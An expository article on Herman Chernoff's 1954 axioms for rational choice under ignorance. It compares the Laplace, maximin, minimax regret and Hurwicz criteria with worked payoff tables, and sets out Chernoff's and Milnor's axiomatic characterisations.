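# Herman Chernoff's 1954 axioms for rational choice without probabilities

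## The problem before Chernoff: four rules for choosing without probabilities

Decision theory studies how a person should choose among options when the results depend on facts the person does not know. Most of the theory assumes the person has probabilities for those facts. In the harder case, called a decision under ignorance, the person knows what might happen and how good or bad each result would be, but has no probabilities. "Rational Selection of Decision Functions", published in *Econometrica* in 1954 by the American statistician Herman Chernoff, sets out conditions, or axioms, that a rational rule for such choices should meet. The axioms single out one rule, which is to treat every possibility as equally likely.

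Chernoff wrote his doctoral thesis at Columbia University under Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory. He then joined the Cowles Commission, an economics research group in Chicago, where he got to know the statistician Leonard J. Savage. Wald and Savage had each proposed a rule for choosing without probabilities, and Chernoff developed his axioms because he was dissatisfied with both rules.

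### Acts, states and utilities

A decision under ignorance can be written as a table. Each row is an act, one of the options open to the person. Each column is a state, one of the ways the world might be, and exactly one state is true. The entry where a row meets a column is the utility of that act if that state is the true one. A criterion is a rule that picks the optimal act, or acts, out of any such table. Four acts and four states are enough to set the main criteria at odds:

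| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The lack of probabilities makes this kind of choice a separate subject. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, starts its modern history with the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk from "true" uncertainty. Under risk, one can calculate the odds, as in a fair game of chance, or estimate them from a long record of similar cases. Under true uncertainty, one can do neither.

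The entries in the table are utilities in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, not sums of money. In the 1947 edition of their *Theory of Games*, they proved that a person whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. Every result has a utility, and a gamble with known odds has a utility equal to the average of its results' utilities, each weighted by its chance. So if a result has utility 2, getting it for certain is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between results with utilities 4 and 0. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but differences between utilities can be meaningfully compared, so utilities carry more information than a ranking from worst to best.

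This allows one to average whole acts. Suppose the person tosses a fair coin and takes a1 on heads and a3 on tails. If s1 is true, the toss is a gamble between 2 and 0, so it is worth 1. It is worth 3 in s2, 0 in s3, and ½ in s4. The toss is therefore itself an act, with the row (1, 3, 0, ½). The calculation uses only the coin's probabilities and assigns none to the states.

Wald insisted that such mixed acts belong among the options. Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, illustrated the point with a reader in a rental library who cannot decide between two detective stories and can always flip a coin. Flipping a coin doesn't help someone who has probabilities for the states, because an average cannot exceed both of the things averaged, but it may help someone who lacks them. The acts (1, 0) and (0, 1) could each yield 0, while a toss between them is worth ½ whichever state is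 true.

Some tables are easy because one act dominates all the others. An act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that a choice should respect dominance. It is harder to choose among acts that nothing dominates, as in the table above, where none of the four rows dominates another.

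### Equal weights, and guarding against the worst

The oldest criterion is the principle of insufficient reason. If there is no reason to think one state likelier than another, count them all equally and choose the act with the highest average utility. Lecture notes from the University of Milan trace the idea to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, and many authors call it the Laplace rule. In the table it gives:

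- a1: (2 + 2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1¼
- a2: (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1
- a3: (0 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1
- a4: (1 + 3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1

So a1 is optimal. TU Delft's slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) recommend the rule to people who can list all the possibilities and are unlikely to meet new ones, which suggests that the answer may depend on which possibilities are listed.

Wald wanted a rule that made no such assumption. From 1939 he treated statistics as deciding what to do, where the unknown state is the true probability distribution behind the data and each decision brings a loss that depends on it. He did not think a statistician could count on having prior probabilities for the possible distributions, so he proposed the minimax rule, which picks the decision whose greatest expected loss is smallest. Stated in utilities, the same rule is maximin, which picks the act whose worst outcome is best.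 The worst entries in the four rows are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so maximin picks a2. Choosing among the acts at random does not improve on this, because every act except a2 yields 0 in s3, so any mixture that includes another act has an expected utility below 1 in that state.

The rule has a clear rationale in the theory of games. In a zero-sum game between two players, one player's loss is the other's gain, so an opponent who can work out your plan will steer you to its worst result. It therefore makes sense to judge a plan by that result. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, drew his results on minimax solutions from theorems about such games, treating Nature as the opponent. But Nature gains nothing from a statistician's mistakes. In his 1950 book, also called *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald granted that one can hardly say Nature wishes to maximise the risk, and said only that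 it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

Wald typically hedged about minimax. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces this wording from Wald's first paper, in 1939, where minimax "seems reasonable", through to his book. Savage knew of no published argument for the rule by anyone who, like Wald, rejected personal probabilities. He reported that Wald said only that it might appeal to some people. Interviewed by Bather (1996) in *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff*, Chernoff remembered that fellow students at Columbia thought Wald too tentative and wondered why he did not simply establish minimax as the correct approach.

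Chernoff came to think the caution was justified, and he gave Bather a grim example. A person can commit suicide or do nothing. Doing nothing may lead to a normal life or to a horrible death. Put the utility of suicide at 0, of the horrible death at −1 and of the normal life at 100 (the numbers are only illustrative):

| Act | Normal life ahead | Horrible death ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0 | 0 |
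| Do nothing | 100 | −1 |

The worst outcome of doing nothing is −1 and the worst outcome of suicide is 0, so maximin picks suicide. Raising the value of the normal life to a million would not change this, because maximin compares only the worst outcomes. Maximin might be sound advice against an opponent trying to cause the horrible death, but it is plainly wrong in an indifferent world. The example shows this without using probabilities.

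Robbins (1951) made the point more gently in his review of Wald's book *Statistical decision functions*. He wrote that treating Nature as an enemy is extremely pessimistic, and that most statisticians have at least a vague sense of which states to expect. He suspected that minimax solutions as such would be of little interest in statistics.

### Savage's step from loss to regret

Savage thought he could rescue the rule by changing what it measures. Some of what a person suffers in a bad state is unavoidable: no available act would have prevented it. Only the rest is a fault in the choice. His own long review of Wald's book, *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), therefore applied the minimax rule to the difference between the best that any available act yields in a state and what the chosen act yields there:

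regret of act a in state s = (highest utility of any available act in s) − (utility of a in s)

Minimax regret picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. The term "regret" remained in use, although Savage preferred "loss". He thought "regret" was emotionally charged and might suggest that the person always finds out afterwards what the better choice would have been.

In Chernoff's example, the change works as intended. Doing nothing has its largest regret, 1, if the horrible death lies ahead, because the best available alternative was worth 0. Suicide has its largest regret, 100, if a normal life lies ahead. Minimax regret therefore picks doing nothing.

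For the main table, the highest utilities in the four columns are 2, 4, 1 and 1. Subtracting each entry from the top of its column gives the regrets:

| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| a3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The optimal act is now a4. The maximin choice, a2, comes last because its guaranteed payoff of 1 is 3 less than the 4 available in s2.

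If the person may toss coins, minimax regret no longer singles out a4. The toss between a1 and a3 has the row (1, 3, 0, ½), so its regrets are 1, 1, 1 and ½. Its largest regret equals that of a4, and no mixture of the four acts has a smaller one. Yet the toss dominates a4, because it is equal in the first three states and better in the fourth. Savage knew that minimax regret can leave such ties, and he paired it with a principle of admissibility, which removes any act that another available act dominates. Together, the two principles pick the toss over a4. The other three rules keep their choices when coins are allowed.

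Savage's main complaint against maximin was that it can make evidence worthless. He imagined a person about to climb a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one has a utility of −1 whether or not the old one is defective. Using the old one has a utility of −10 if it is defective and +1 if it is sound. Suppose a free test gives the right verdict 99 times in 100, whether the ladder is defective or sound. If the ladder is defective, a person who follows the test has an expected utility of 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09. This is below −1, so a person using maximin would still throw the ladder away, and would do so with any test that sometimes reports a defective ladder as sound.

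Regret gives the sensible answer, which is to follow the test. Using a defective ladder is 9 units worse than replacing it, and replacing a sound one is 2 units worse than using it. Following the test therefore has an expected regret of 0.09 if the ladder is defective and 0.02 if it is sound, while throwing the ladder away regardless of the test has a regret of 2 if it is sound. This was a serious advantage for a theory of statistics, which is about learning from observations. Savage called the version based on plain utilities "utterly untenable".

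Wald had missed the difference between regret and loss because, in the problems he regarded as typical, the best available act in each state has zero loss. For example, a correct verdict on a hypothesis incurs no loss. In such problems, regret equals loss, so the two rules agree. Savage at first thought the idea of regret was Wald's, but Wald told him it was not and said he was tentatively sympathetic to it. The two rules are still sometimes confused, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes, though they agree only in special cases.

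The same fact limits the cure, because any objection drawn from a problem of Wald's typical kind applies to both rules. Robbins and Savage both cited the following example. A statistician sees n tosses of a biased coin and must estimate p, its chance of landing heads, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. The usual estimate is the observed share of heads, and its expected penalty is p(1 − p)/n. The minimax estimate is slightly closer to one half, and its expected penalty is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every p. With 10,000 tosses, the minimax estimate is about 2 per cent better when p is exactly one half. It is worse when p is below about 0.43 or above about 0.57, and at p = 0.8 the usual estimate has a penalty roughly a third smaller. Few people would give up so much elsewhere for such a small gain near one half. By 1954 Savage was calling minimax, even in his own version, a rule of thumb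 at best.

He did find one setting where the rule seemed natural. If a group must act together and its members disagree about the probabilities, it can treat each member as a state and choose the act with the smallest maximum loss, as judged by any member. This supports the rule as a compromise between opinions, but it does not help a single person who has no opinion about the probabilities.

### Hurwicz's weighted average

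A fourth rule appeared in the same year as Savage's review. Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize for work on the design of economic mechanisms, stated it in February 1951 in a three-page Cowles Commission discussion paper, number 356, entitled "A Class of Criteria for Decision-Making under Ignorance". The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* reconstructs the episode from the Cowles papers. If maximin is too gloomy because it looks only at the worst outcome, one can let the best outcome count as well:

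score of an act = α × (its best utility) + (1 − α) × (its worst utility)

Here α, the weight on the best outcome, is a number between 0 and 1 that the person fixes in advance. At α = 0 the rule is maximin, and at α = 1 only the best outcome counts. Some texts attach α to the worst outcome instead. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) does this and calls α a pessimism index, so a value taken from one text may mean the reverse in another.

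The scores in the table are:

- a1: 2α + 0(1 − α) = 2α
- a2: 1α + 1(1 − α) = 1
- a3: 4α + 0(1 − α) = 4α
- a4: 3α + 0(1 − α) = 3α

For any α above zero, a3 scores higher than a1 and a4. It also beats a2 when 4α exceeds 1, so the rule selects a3 for any α above ¼. At exactly ¼, a2 and a3 tie, and below that the rule selects a2, the maximin choice. Even a fairly cautious person, with α at 0.3, would have to pick a3, which yields nothing in three of the four states. The formula ignores the number of states in which an act does well, so it gives (0, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 4, 4) the same score.

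Each of the four acts is optimal under some rule, so people can accept the same states and utilities and still choose different acts. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* calls such conflicts disturbing. Examples like the suicide case can discredit a rule, but they are a poor way to choose one, because every rule seems to have a counterexample (Chernoff soon found one for minimax regret) and we have no way to weigh one counterexample against another. Deciding which rule was right first required a standard for judging rules, and that standard had to come from something other than more examples.

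## Chernoff's axioms, 1949 to 1954

Chernoff was 24 when he moved to the Cowles Commission in 1948. One of his new colleagues, the economist Kenneth Arrow, came back from a summer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, with a proof that no general method of combining people's preferences into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One of the conditions was the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Applied to a single person, it means roughly that the choice between two acts should not depend on a third act that the person does not choose.

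### An unchosen act that changes the choice

Chernoff tried this condition on minimax regret, and the rule failed. Suppose coin tosses are not available and the person can choose a or b, or perhaps also c:

| Act | s1 | s2 | Largest regret, only a and b available | Largest regret, c available too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| b | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| c | 0 | 11 | – | 8 |

From a and b alone, the rule picks a. Once c becomes available it picks b, although nobody wants c.

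Adding c raises the best available utility in s2 from 4 to 11, so the regrets of a and b in that state both rise by 7. Act a is still 6 better than b in s1 and 4 worse in s2, but the rule depends only on each act's largest regret. Before c was added, the largest regrets were a's in s2 and b's in s1. Now both are in s2, where b is better.

Allowing randomizing would spoil this example, because a coin toss between a and c is worth (4, 5½) and dominates b. But minimax regret still fails in other cases. If the acts are (10, 0) and (6, 6), it selects a mixture that uses (6, 6) with probability 0.6, which gives the row (7.6, 3.6). When the act (0, 10) is added, it selects (6, 6) for certain, even though that choice was already available.

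Chernoff took the problem to Savage in 1949. He told Bather that Savage argued for a while that the example proved how good the criterion was, and then agreed that the criterion was wrong. Chernoff did not describe the argument. Savage may have reasoned that with c available, a person who picks a could miss 11 in s2 instead of 4, and that perhaps this should count. But the presence of c is no evidence about which state is true, and it does not change what a or b would yield. Savage still put minimax regret forward in his 1951 review and conceded the point in print only later. In conversation, he was already suggesting developing the ideas of Bruno de Finetti instead. De Finetti was an Italian mathematician who based decision theory on personal probabilities.

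### A contradiction in the first list

Chernoff wanted to know whether one could do without such probabilities. He listed the principles he thought an objective decision rule should satisfy, to see which rules met them all. The result was a Cowles discussion paper, "Remarks on Rational Selection of a Decision Function", which Boot (1965), in *Decision criteria*, lists as Statistics 326 and 326A.

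No criterion could satisfy every requirement on the list, even with a finite number of states. Chernoff found that dropping one requirement removed the contradiction but left only one criterion, the principle of insufficient reason. He held the work back for a few years, hoping that time would resolve the matter, and did not publish it until 1954. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* notes that Hurwicz cited 326A as the source of his own axioms, so other theorists were using the draft by February 1951.

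Chernoff does not say in his recollections which requirement he cancelled. It must have been one that equal weighting violates, since equal weighting satisfies the rest. It may have been column duplication, the condition that splitting a state into two copies with identical utilities does not change which acts are optimal. Equal weighting violates this condition because it counts the split state twice, but identifying it as the cancelled requirement is only a guess from the logic.

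### The axioms

The economist Eric Maskin later restated Chernoff's result in a convenient form, using seven conditions, in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979). Let A and B be finite sets of available acts, and let O(A) be the set of acts in A that are optimal under the criterion. O(A) must always contain at least one act.

Two conditions concern what happens when the set of acts shrinks or grows. The contraction condition requires that an act optimal in a large set stays optimal in any smaller set that contains it:

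if x ∈ A, A ⊆ B and x ∈ O(B), then x ∈ O(A)

If an act is among the best of ten, it should still be among the best after some of the others are removed. Minimax regret violates this condition, since it makes b optimal in {a, b, c} but not in {a, b}.

The expansion condition covers growth. An optimal act can lose that status in a larger set only if at least one of the added acts is optimal there:

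if A ⊆ B, x ∈ O(A) and x ∉ O(B), then O(B) contains an act that is not in A

If none of the added options is optimal, x should remain optimal. Minimax regret violates this condition too, because a stops being optimal when c is added, even though c is not optimal either.

Maskin treats Chernoff's Postulate 4 as equivalent to contraction and expansion combined. Together, these two conditions are weaker than requiring the criterion to rank all acts from best to worst. For example, a rule under which every undominated act is optimal satisfies both. Under this rule, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both optimal, but if (2, 0) becomes available, (0, 1) remains optimal and (1, 0) does not. Under a ranking, acts that tied would have to remain optimal or cease to be optimal together. Chernoff therefore did not assume a ranking at the start, though his theorem concludes with one.

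Two more conditions deal with dominance. Weak dominance requires that if x is optimal and an available act y is at least as good in every state, then y is optimal as well:

if x ∈ O(A), y ∈ A and y ≥ x in every state, then y ∈ O(A)

Admissibility, which Savage had added to minimax regret, excludes dominated acts:

if y ∈ A, y ≥ x in every state and y > x in at least one, then x ∉ O(A)

Neither needs much defence. Whichever state is true, the person loses nothing by taking y instead of x.

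Column linearity requires that adding the same amount to every act's utility in one state does not change which acts are optimal:

if B comes from A by adding k to every act's utility in state s, then x ∈ O(A) exactly when the altered x ∈ O(B)

Suppose somebody promises a person a gift if it rains, whatever that person decides to do. The gift makes rain more welcome, but it makes no act better or worse compared with the others. The condition that the gift should not change the person's choice only makes sense if differences between utilities have a meaning, as they do on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale.

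Convexity requires that if two acts are optimal, an available act halfway between them is optimal too:

if x, y ∈ O(A) and ½x + ½y ∈ A, then ½x + ½y ∈ O(A)

The halfway act is worth the same as a fair coin toss between x and y. If the person would be right to take either x or y, it seems they would also be right to let the coin decide.

Finally, symmetry requires that relabelling the states does not change which acts are optimal. If π is a way of rearranging the columns:

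x ∈ O(A) exactly when πx ∈ O(πA)

Symmetry is the only condition on the list that depends on ignorance. A person who was sure that s1 had a probability of 0.9 and s2 a probability of 0.1 could accept all the other conditions and maximise expected utility, but would reject symmetry. Someone with no idea which state is true has no grounds for treating the s1 and s2 columns differently.

Chernoff proved that a criterion satisfies all these conditions if and only if it is the principle of insufficient reason. Milnor soon reached the same rule from a different set of axioms. According to Sinn (1980), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote an influential textbook on games and decisions, complained that both sets of axioms are technical and have little intuitive appeal.

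### Rubin's postulate

Column linearity is probably the condition that most needs an argument, and the statistician Herman Rubin supplied one. Ellsberg (2001), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, his 1962 doctoral thesis, attributes an axiom in Chernoff's system to Rubin. Rubin's postulate concerns two decision problems with the same acts and the same states. One is real, and the other is trivial because the payoff depends only on the state. A person must pick an act before a device with known probabilities determines which problem they face. According to the postulate, the person should pick an act that is optimal in the real problem, since the choice doesn't matter in the trivial one.

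Maximin violates this postulate. Suppose the real problem offers (3, 0) and (1, 1), so a person following maximin picks (1, 1). Now a fair coin decides between this problem and a trivial one that pays 0 in s1 and 10 in s2 whatever the person does. Averaging over the coin toss turns the two acts into (1½, 5) and (½, 5½). Their worst outcomes are now 1½ and ½, so the person switches to the first act. A defender of maximin might reply that the trivial problem has made s2 safe, leaving only s1 to guard against.

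Ellsberg calls Rubin's postulate the only axiom in Chernoff's system that maximin violates. This is strictly true only if maximin breaks ties with a rule such as comparing the next-worst outcomes. Otherwise maximin also violates admissibility, because it counts (1, 1) and (1, 2) as equally good.

Column linearity follows from Rubin's postulate in two steps. The proof starts with any table and a second table made by adding k to every entry in one of its columns.

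- Toss a fair coin between the original table and a trivial problem that pays k in that column's state and 0 in the others. On average, every entry is half the matching entry in the second table.
- Toss a fair coin between the second table and a trivial problem that always pays 0. The averages are the same as before.

Under the postulate, the averaged table has the same optimal acts as both the original table and the second table. The original and second tables therefore have the same optimal acts, as column linearity requires.

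Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, also matches both conditions with Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that a choice between two acts not depend on their outcomes in states where those outcomes are the same. Rubin's version assumes a coin with known odds and utilities already fixed by the person's choices among gambles. According to Ellsberg, Savage did not make it a basic postulate because he wanted to derive probabilities and utilities from choices. These assumptions were not a problem for Chernoff, who took von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities for granted and avoided only probabilities for the states.

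Rubin had seen that such a condition has strong consequences. In an interview with Bock (2004), *Conversations with Herman Rubin*, he recalled that in 1947 researchers at Cowles were trying to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to unknown states. He noticed that adding one simple axiom made the utility of an act a weighted sum of its utilities in the separate states, with no negative weights. He did not state the axiom in the interview. Chernoff remembered that soon after the 1949 conversation with Savage, Rubin wrote a two-page derivation showing that any coherent procedure must use such weights. Chernoff thought he had kept a copy, but it is lost. If an act's value is a weighted sum, symmetry presumably requires the weights to be equal.

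### Why the axioms lead to equal weights

For two states, one can prove the theorem with little more than mirror images and midpoints. The argument here is a reconstruction and may differ from Chernoff's.

Column linearity reduces the comparison of any two acts to a comparison between an act z and the act 0 = (0, 0). For example, subtracting 2 from both acts in s1 and 4 from both in s2 turns (5, 1) and (2, 4) into (3, −3) and (0, 0), without changing the choice between them. If z's entries add up to zero, the original acts had equal totals. If they add up to less than zero, the act that became z had the lower total. The proof therefore has to show that z ties with 0 when its total is zero and loses to 0 when its total is negative.

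Start with ties. Let z = (k, −k), let z′ = (−k, k) be its mirror image, and consider the set {z, z′, 0}.

1. Swapping the two states turns z into z′ and leaves the set as it was. By symmetry, z and z′ are either both optimal or both not.
2. If both are optimal, so is 0, by convexity, because it lies halfway between them. If neither is, 0 is the only act left and must be optimal. Either way, 0 is optimal in this set.
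3. By contraction, 0 is optimal in {z, 0} and also in {z′, 0}.
4. Take {z′, 0}, add k to both acts in s1 and subtract k from both in s2. This turns z′ into 0 and 0 into z. Since 0 was optimal before the change, column linearity makes z optimal in {z, 0}.

So z and 0 are both optimal when the person must choose between them.

Now let z have a negative total, for example z = (3, −5). Its mirror image is z′ = (−5, 3) and their midpoint is m = (−1, −1). Consider the set {z, z′, m, 0}.

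1. The act 0 dominates m, so by admissibility m is not optimal.
2. If z or z′ were optimal, both would be, by symmetry, and convexity would then make m optimal. So neither is.
3. This leaves 0 as the only optimal act in the set.
4. Suppose z were optimal in the smaller set {z, 0}. It would lose that status when z′ and m joined the set, although neither of them is optimal there. The expansion condition forbids this, so z is not optimal against 0.

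The same steps work for any negative total, since the midpoint then has two equal negative entries. If z's own entries are equal, 0 dominates z directly. The positive case follows from the negative one, because subtracting z from both acts turns z into 0 and 0 into −z, which has a negative total and loses.

For larger sets, contraction proves that only acts with the highest total can be optimal. An act that is optimal in the whole set must be optimal against each rival alone, so no rival can have a higher total. The rest of the proof shows that every act with the highest total is optimal. It shifts the columns so that the act in question becomes 0 and no other act has a positive total. It then adds to the set the mirror image of every act and the midpoint of each mirrored pair. An act with a negative total cannot be optimal in this enlarged set, because the midpoint between it and its mirror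 image would also be optimal, and 0 dominates that midpoint. So some act with a total of zero is optimal, and so is its mirror image. Their midpoint is 0, so 0 is optimal in the enlarged set and, by contraction, in the original one.

With more than two states, a single swap is not enough, and the proof must average over more permutations of an act's entries. Maskin states the theorem for any finite number of states but gives no proof.

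According to the theorem, a person who obeys Chernoff's axioms chooses exactly as if each of n states had a probability of 1/n. The axioms only restrict which acts a person may call optimal, without assuming that the states are equally likely, as the usual case for equal weighting does. The only probabilities they rely on are those of coins and similar devices.

Removing axioms one at a time shows where the equal weights come from. The two-state proof doesn't use weak dominance, so removing it changes nothing. Without symmetry, any fixed positive weights would satisfy the remaining axioms, such as 0.7 and 0.3. Without column linearity, a person could give extra importance to bad outcomes, for instance by scoring an act as minus the sum of 2^(−u) over its utilities u. This puts (1, 1) above (2, 0), although their totals are equal. Without convexity, a person could call every undominated act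 optimal and use no weights. Given (4, 0), (0, 4), (3, 3) and (2, 2), this person would accept any of them except (2, 2), which (3, 3) dominates. That breaks convexity, because (2, 2) lies halfway between (4, 0) and (0, 4), but it satisfies every other axiom. The policy is hardly absurd for someone who has no idea which state is true, so convexity excludes more than its modest rationale about coin tosses suggests.

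## Milnor and Hurwicz: which axioms each rule keeps

Chernoff started with a list of axioms and asked which rule satisfied them, while the mathematician John Milnor started with the rules. In "Games Against Nature" he took the four that statisticians and economists were already debating and found, for each, a set of axioms that no other rule satisfies. He wrote the paper as a RAND memorandum in 1951, when, according to *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, he had recently finished his undergraduate degree and was starting a doctorate in knot theory. He published it in 1954, the same year as Chernoff's article, in a book of papers from a seminar held in Santa Monica.

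Suppes (1955) summarized Milnor's results in a review of *Decision Processes*. None of the four rules has every property that seems desirable, but each is the only rule that has a particular set of them. Someone choosing between the rules can therefore ask which axioms they are least willing to give up.

### Ten axioms and four rules

Chernoff's criteria only pick out the optimal acts. Milnor's rank all the acts in a table, and his axioms are conditions on the ranking:

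- Ordering: the rule compares any two acts, and if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Symmetry: relabelling the acts or the states does not change the ranking.
- Strong domination: an act that is better than another in every state ranks above it.
- Continuity: if x is at least as good as y in each of a series of tables, and the entries of those tables approach the entries of a final table, then x is at least as good as y in the final table.
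- Linearity: multiplying every entry in the table by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, does not change the ranking.
- Row adjunction: adding a new act does not change the ranking of the old ones.
- Special row adjunction: the same, but only for new acts that do not beat all the old ones in any state.
- Column linearity: giving every act the same bonus in one state does not change the ranking.
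- Column duplication: splitting a state in two does not change the ranking.
- Convexity: an act halfway between two equally good acts is at least as good as they are.

The table below follows Maskin's statement of Milnor's theorems and, for minimax regret, the description in Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006). "Key" marks the axioms that together single out a rule, "yes" marks other axioms the rule satisfies, and "no" marks axioms it violates. The Hurwicz column assumes α > 0, since the rule is maximin when α = 0.

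| Axiom | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | key | key | key | key |
| Symmetry | key | key | key | key |
| Strong domination | key | key | key | key |
| Continuity | yes | key | key | key |
| Linearity | yes | yes | key | yes |
| Row adjunction | key | key | key | no |
| Special row adjunction | yes | yes | yes | key |
| Column linearity | key | no | no | key |
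| Column duplication | no | key | key | key |
| Convexity | yes | key | no | key |

Every rule satisfies symmetry, so the axiom is not the same as assuming equal probabilities, though it can look that way. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, makes this point in defence of a version of the axiom. Symmetry requires a person to treat (2, 1) and (1, 2) as equally good, as equal probabilities would, but so do maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz criterion. Equal weights follow only when symmetry is combined with other axioms.

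Every rule also satisfies strong domination, though maximin does so only because the number of states is finite. In *Characterizing cautious choice*, Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) give a counterexample with infinitely many states. The person names a whole number, the state is some other whole number, and the utility rises with the person's number minus the state's but stays between two fixed limits. However large a number the person names, the state may be so much larger that the utility is arbitrarily close to the lower limit. Maximin therefore ranks all the acts equally, although naming 8 is better than naming 7 in every state. They do not regard this as a flaw, since they take maximin to be a rule for avoiding disasters and not for finding the best act.

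### Where each rule fails

Maximin violates column linearity. It ranks (1, 1) above (0, 5), because the worst outcomes are 1 and 0. If both acts gain 10 in the first state, they become (11, 1) and (10, 5). The worst outcomes are now 1 and 5, so the ranking reverses. Yet the first act is still 1 better in the first state and 4 worse in the second.

The Hurwicz criterion violates convexity for any α above 0. The acts (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both score α, but their midpoint (½, ½, 0) has a best outcome of ½ and scores α/2. The example uses a third state because with two states the rule violates convexity only if α is above ½.

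At α = 0.3, the two acts score 0.3 each and a fair coin toss between them scores 0.15, so the person prefers a certain 0.2 to the toss. But whichever act the toss selects, the person then prefers that act to the certain 0.2, which is awkward in practice.

The same two acts show that Hurwicz's rule also violates column linearity. Adding 10 to both payoffs in the first state gives (11, 0, 0) and (10, 1, 0), which score 11α and 10α, so the acts no longer tie.

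Minimax regret violates row adjunction, as Chernoff's example with a, b and c showed. It satisfies the special version, because adding an act that is not the best in any state leaves the existing regrets unchanged. The Laplace rule violates only one axiom in the table, column duplication.

### Sorting and subtracting

Milnor derives the Laplace rule from ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity. His derivation is shorter than Chernoff's and needs only simple arithmetic.

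The first step is to show that rearranging an act's entries makes it neither better nor worse. For example, swapping the first two states turns (9, 0, 0) into (0, 9, 0) and vice versa, so the two acts tie by symmetry. A series of such swaps can produce any other arrangement, and each swap yields an act that ties with the one before it. By row adjunction, adding all these intermediate acts to the table doesn't change the comparisons already made, so the first act ties with the last by ordering.

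It follows that one may sort the entries of each act from lowest to highest before comparing them. By column linearity, one may also subtract the smaller entry in each column from both acts. Repeating these two operations settles the comparison between (9, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 1), which both add up to 9:

| Operation | First act | Second act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (9, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 1) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 9) | (1, 4, 4) |
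| Subtract 0, 0 and 4 | (0, 0, 5) | (1, 4, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 1, 4) |
| Subtract 0, 0 and 4 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The acts are now identical, so the original acts tie. The method works for any two acts with the same total. After the first subtraction no entry is negative, and each later round turns at least one more entry into 0, so the process must end. Each subtraction takes the same amount from both totals, so the totals stay equal, and when one act's entries are all 0, the other's are too.

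Strong domination settles the remaining cases. Compare (9, 0, 0), which adds up to 9, with (4, 4, 4), which adds up to 12. Adding 1 to every entry of the first act gives (10, 1, 1), which also adds up to 12 and so ties with (4, 4, 4). Since (10, 1, 1) is better than (9, 0, 0) in every state, (4, 4, 4) must also be better than (9, 0, 0). The same argument works for any two acts with different totals, because adding an equal amount to every entry of the act with the lower total can make the totals match. Acts therefore rank by their totals, or equivalently by their averages.

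The proof also shows why this conclusion doesn't hold for minimax regret, even though the rule satisfies column linearity. Sorting adds new acts to the table, and under minimax regret new acts can change how existing ones compare. With only (9, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 1) available, the largest regrets are 4 and 5, so the rule ranks the first act above the second instead of tying them.

### What Milnor assumes and Chernoff does not

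Chernoff's and Milnor's lists both include symmetry and column linearity, but Milnor omits convexity, and his dominance axiom is weaker than Chernoff's admissibility. As Gustafsson notes, maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz criterion all violate admissibility, so requiring it from the start would have eliminated three of the four rules Milnor compared.

In exchange, Milnor assumes a complete ranking from the start. Maskin's version of the two theorems makes the difference exact. In terms of optimal acts, ordering and row adjunction amount to the contraction condition plus one more requirement:

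if x, y ∈ O(A) and A ⊆ B, then x ∈ O(B) exactly when y ∈ O(B)

Chernoff's expansion condition is weaker than this.

Milnor's ordering axiom immediately excludes the policy of calling every undominated act optimal, whereas Chernoff needed convexity to exclude it.

A person who has no idea which state is true may well find that some acts cannot be compared. Milnor's axioms assume that every pair can be ranked, so they give that person no reason to think otherwise. Chernoff at least tries to give one, with his claim about coin tosses. This probably makes his theorem the more interesting argument for equal weights, although Milnor's is much easier to follow.

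### When only the best and worst outcomes matter

Hurwicz reached a very different result from a similar starting point. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, he was less interested in his own weighted average than in the whole class of rules that depend only on an act's best and worst outcomes. One such rule might give the best outcome less weight as the gap between best and worst grows. He characterised the class at the end of 1951 in Cowles paper 370, "Optimality Criteria for Decision-Making under Ignorance". Arrow later helped him simplify the argument, and they published the new version in 1972.

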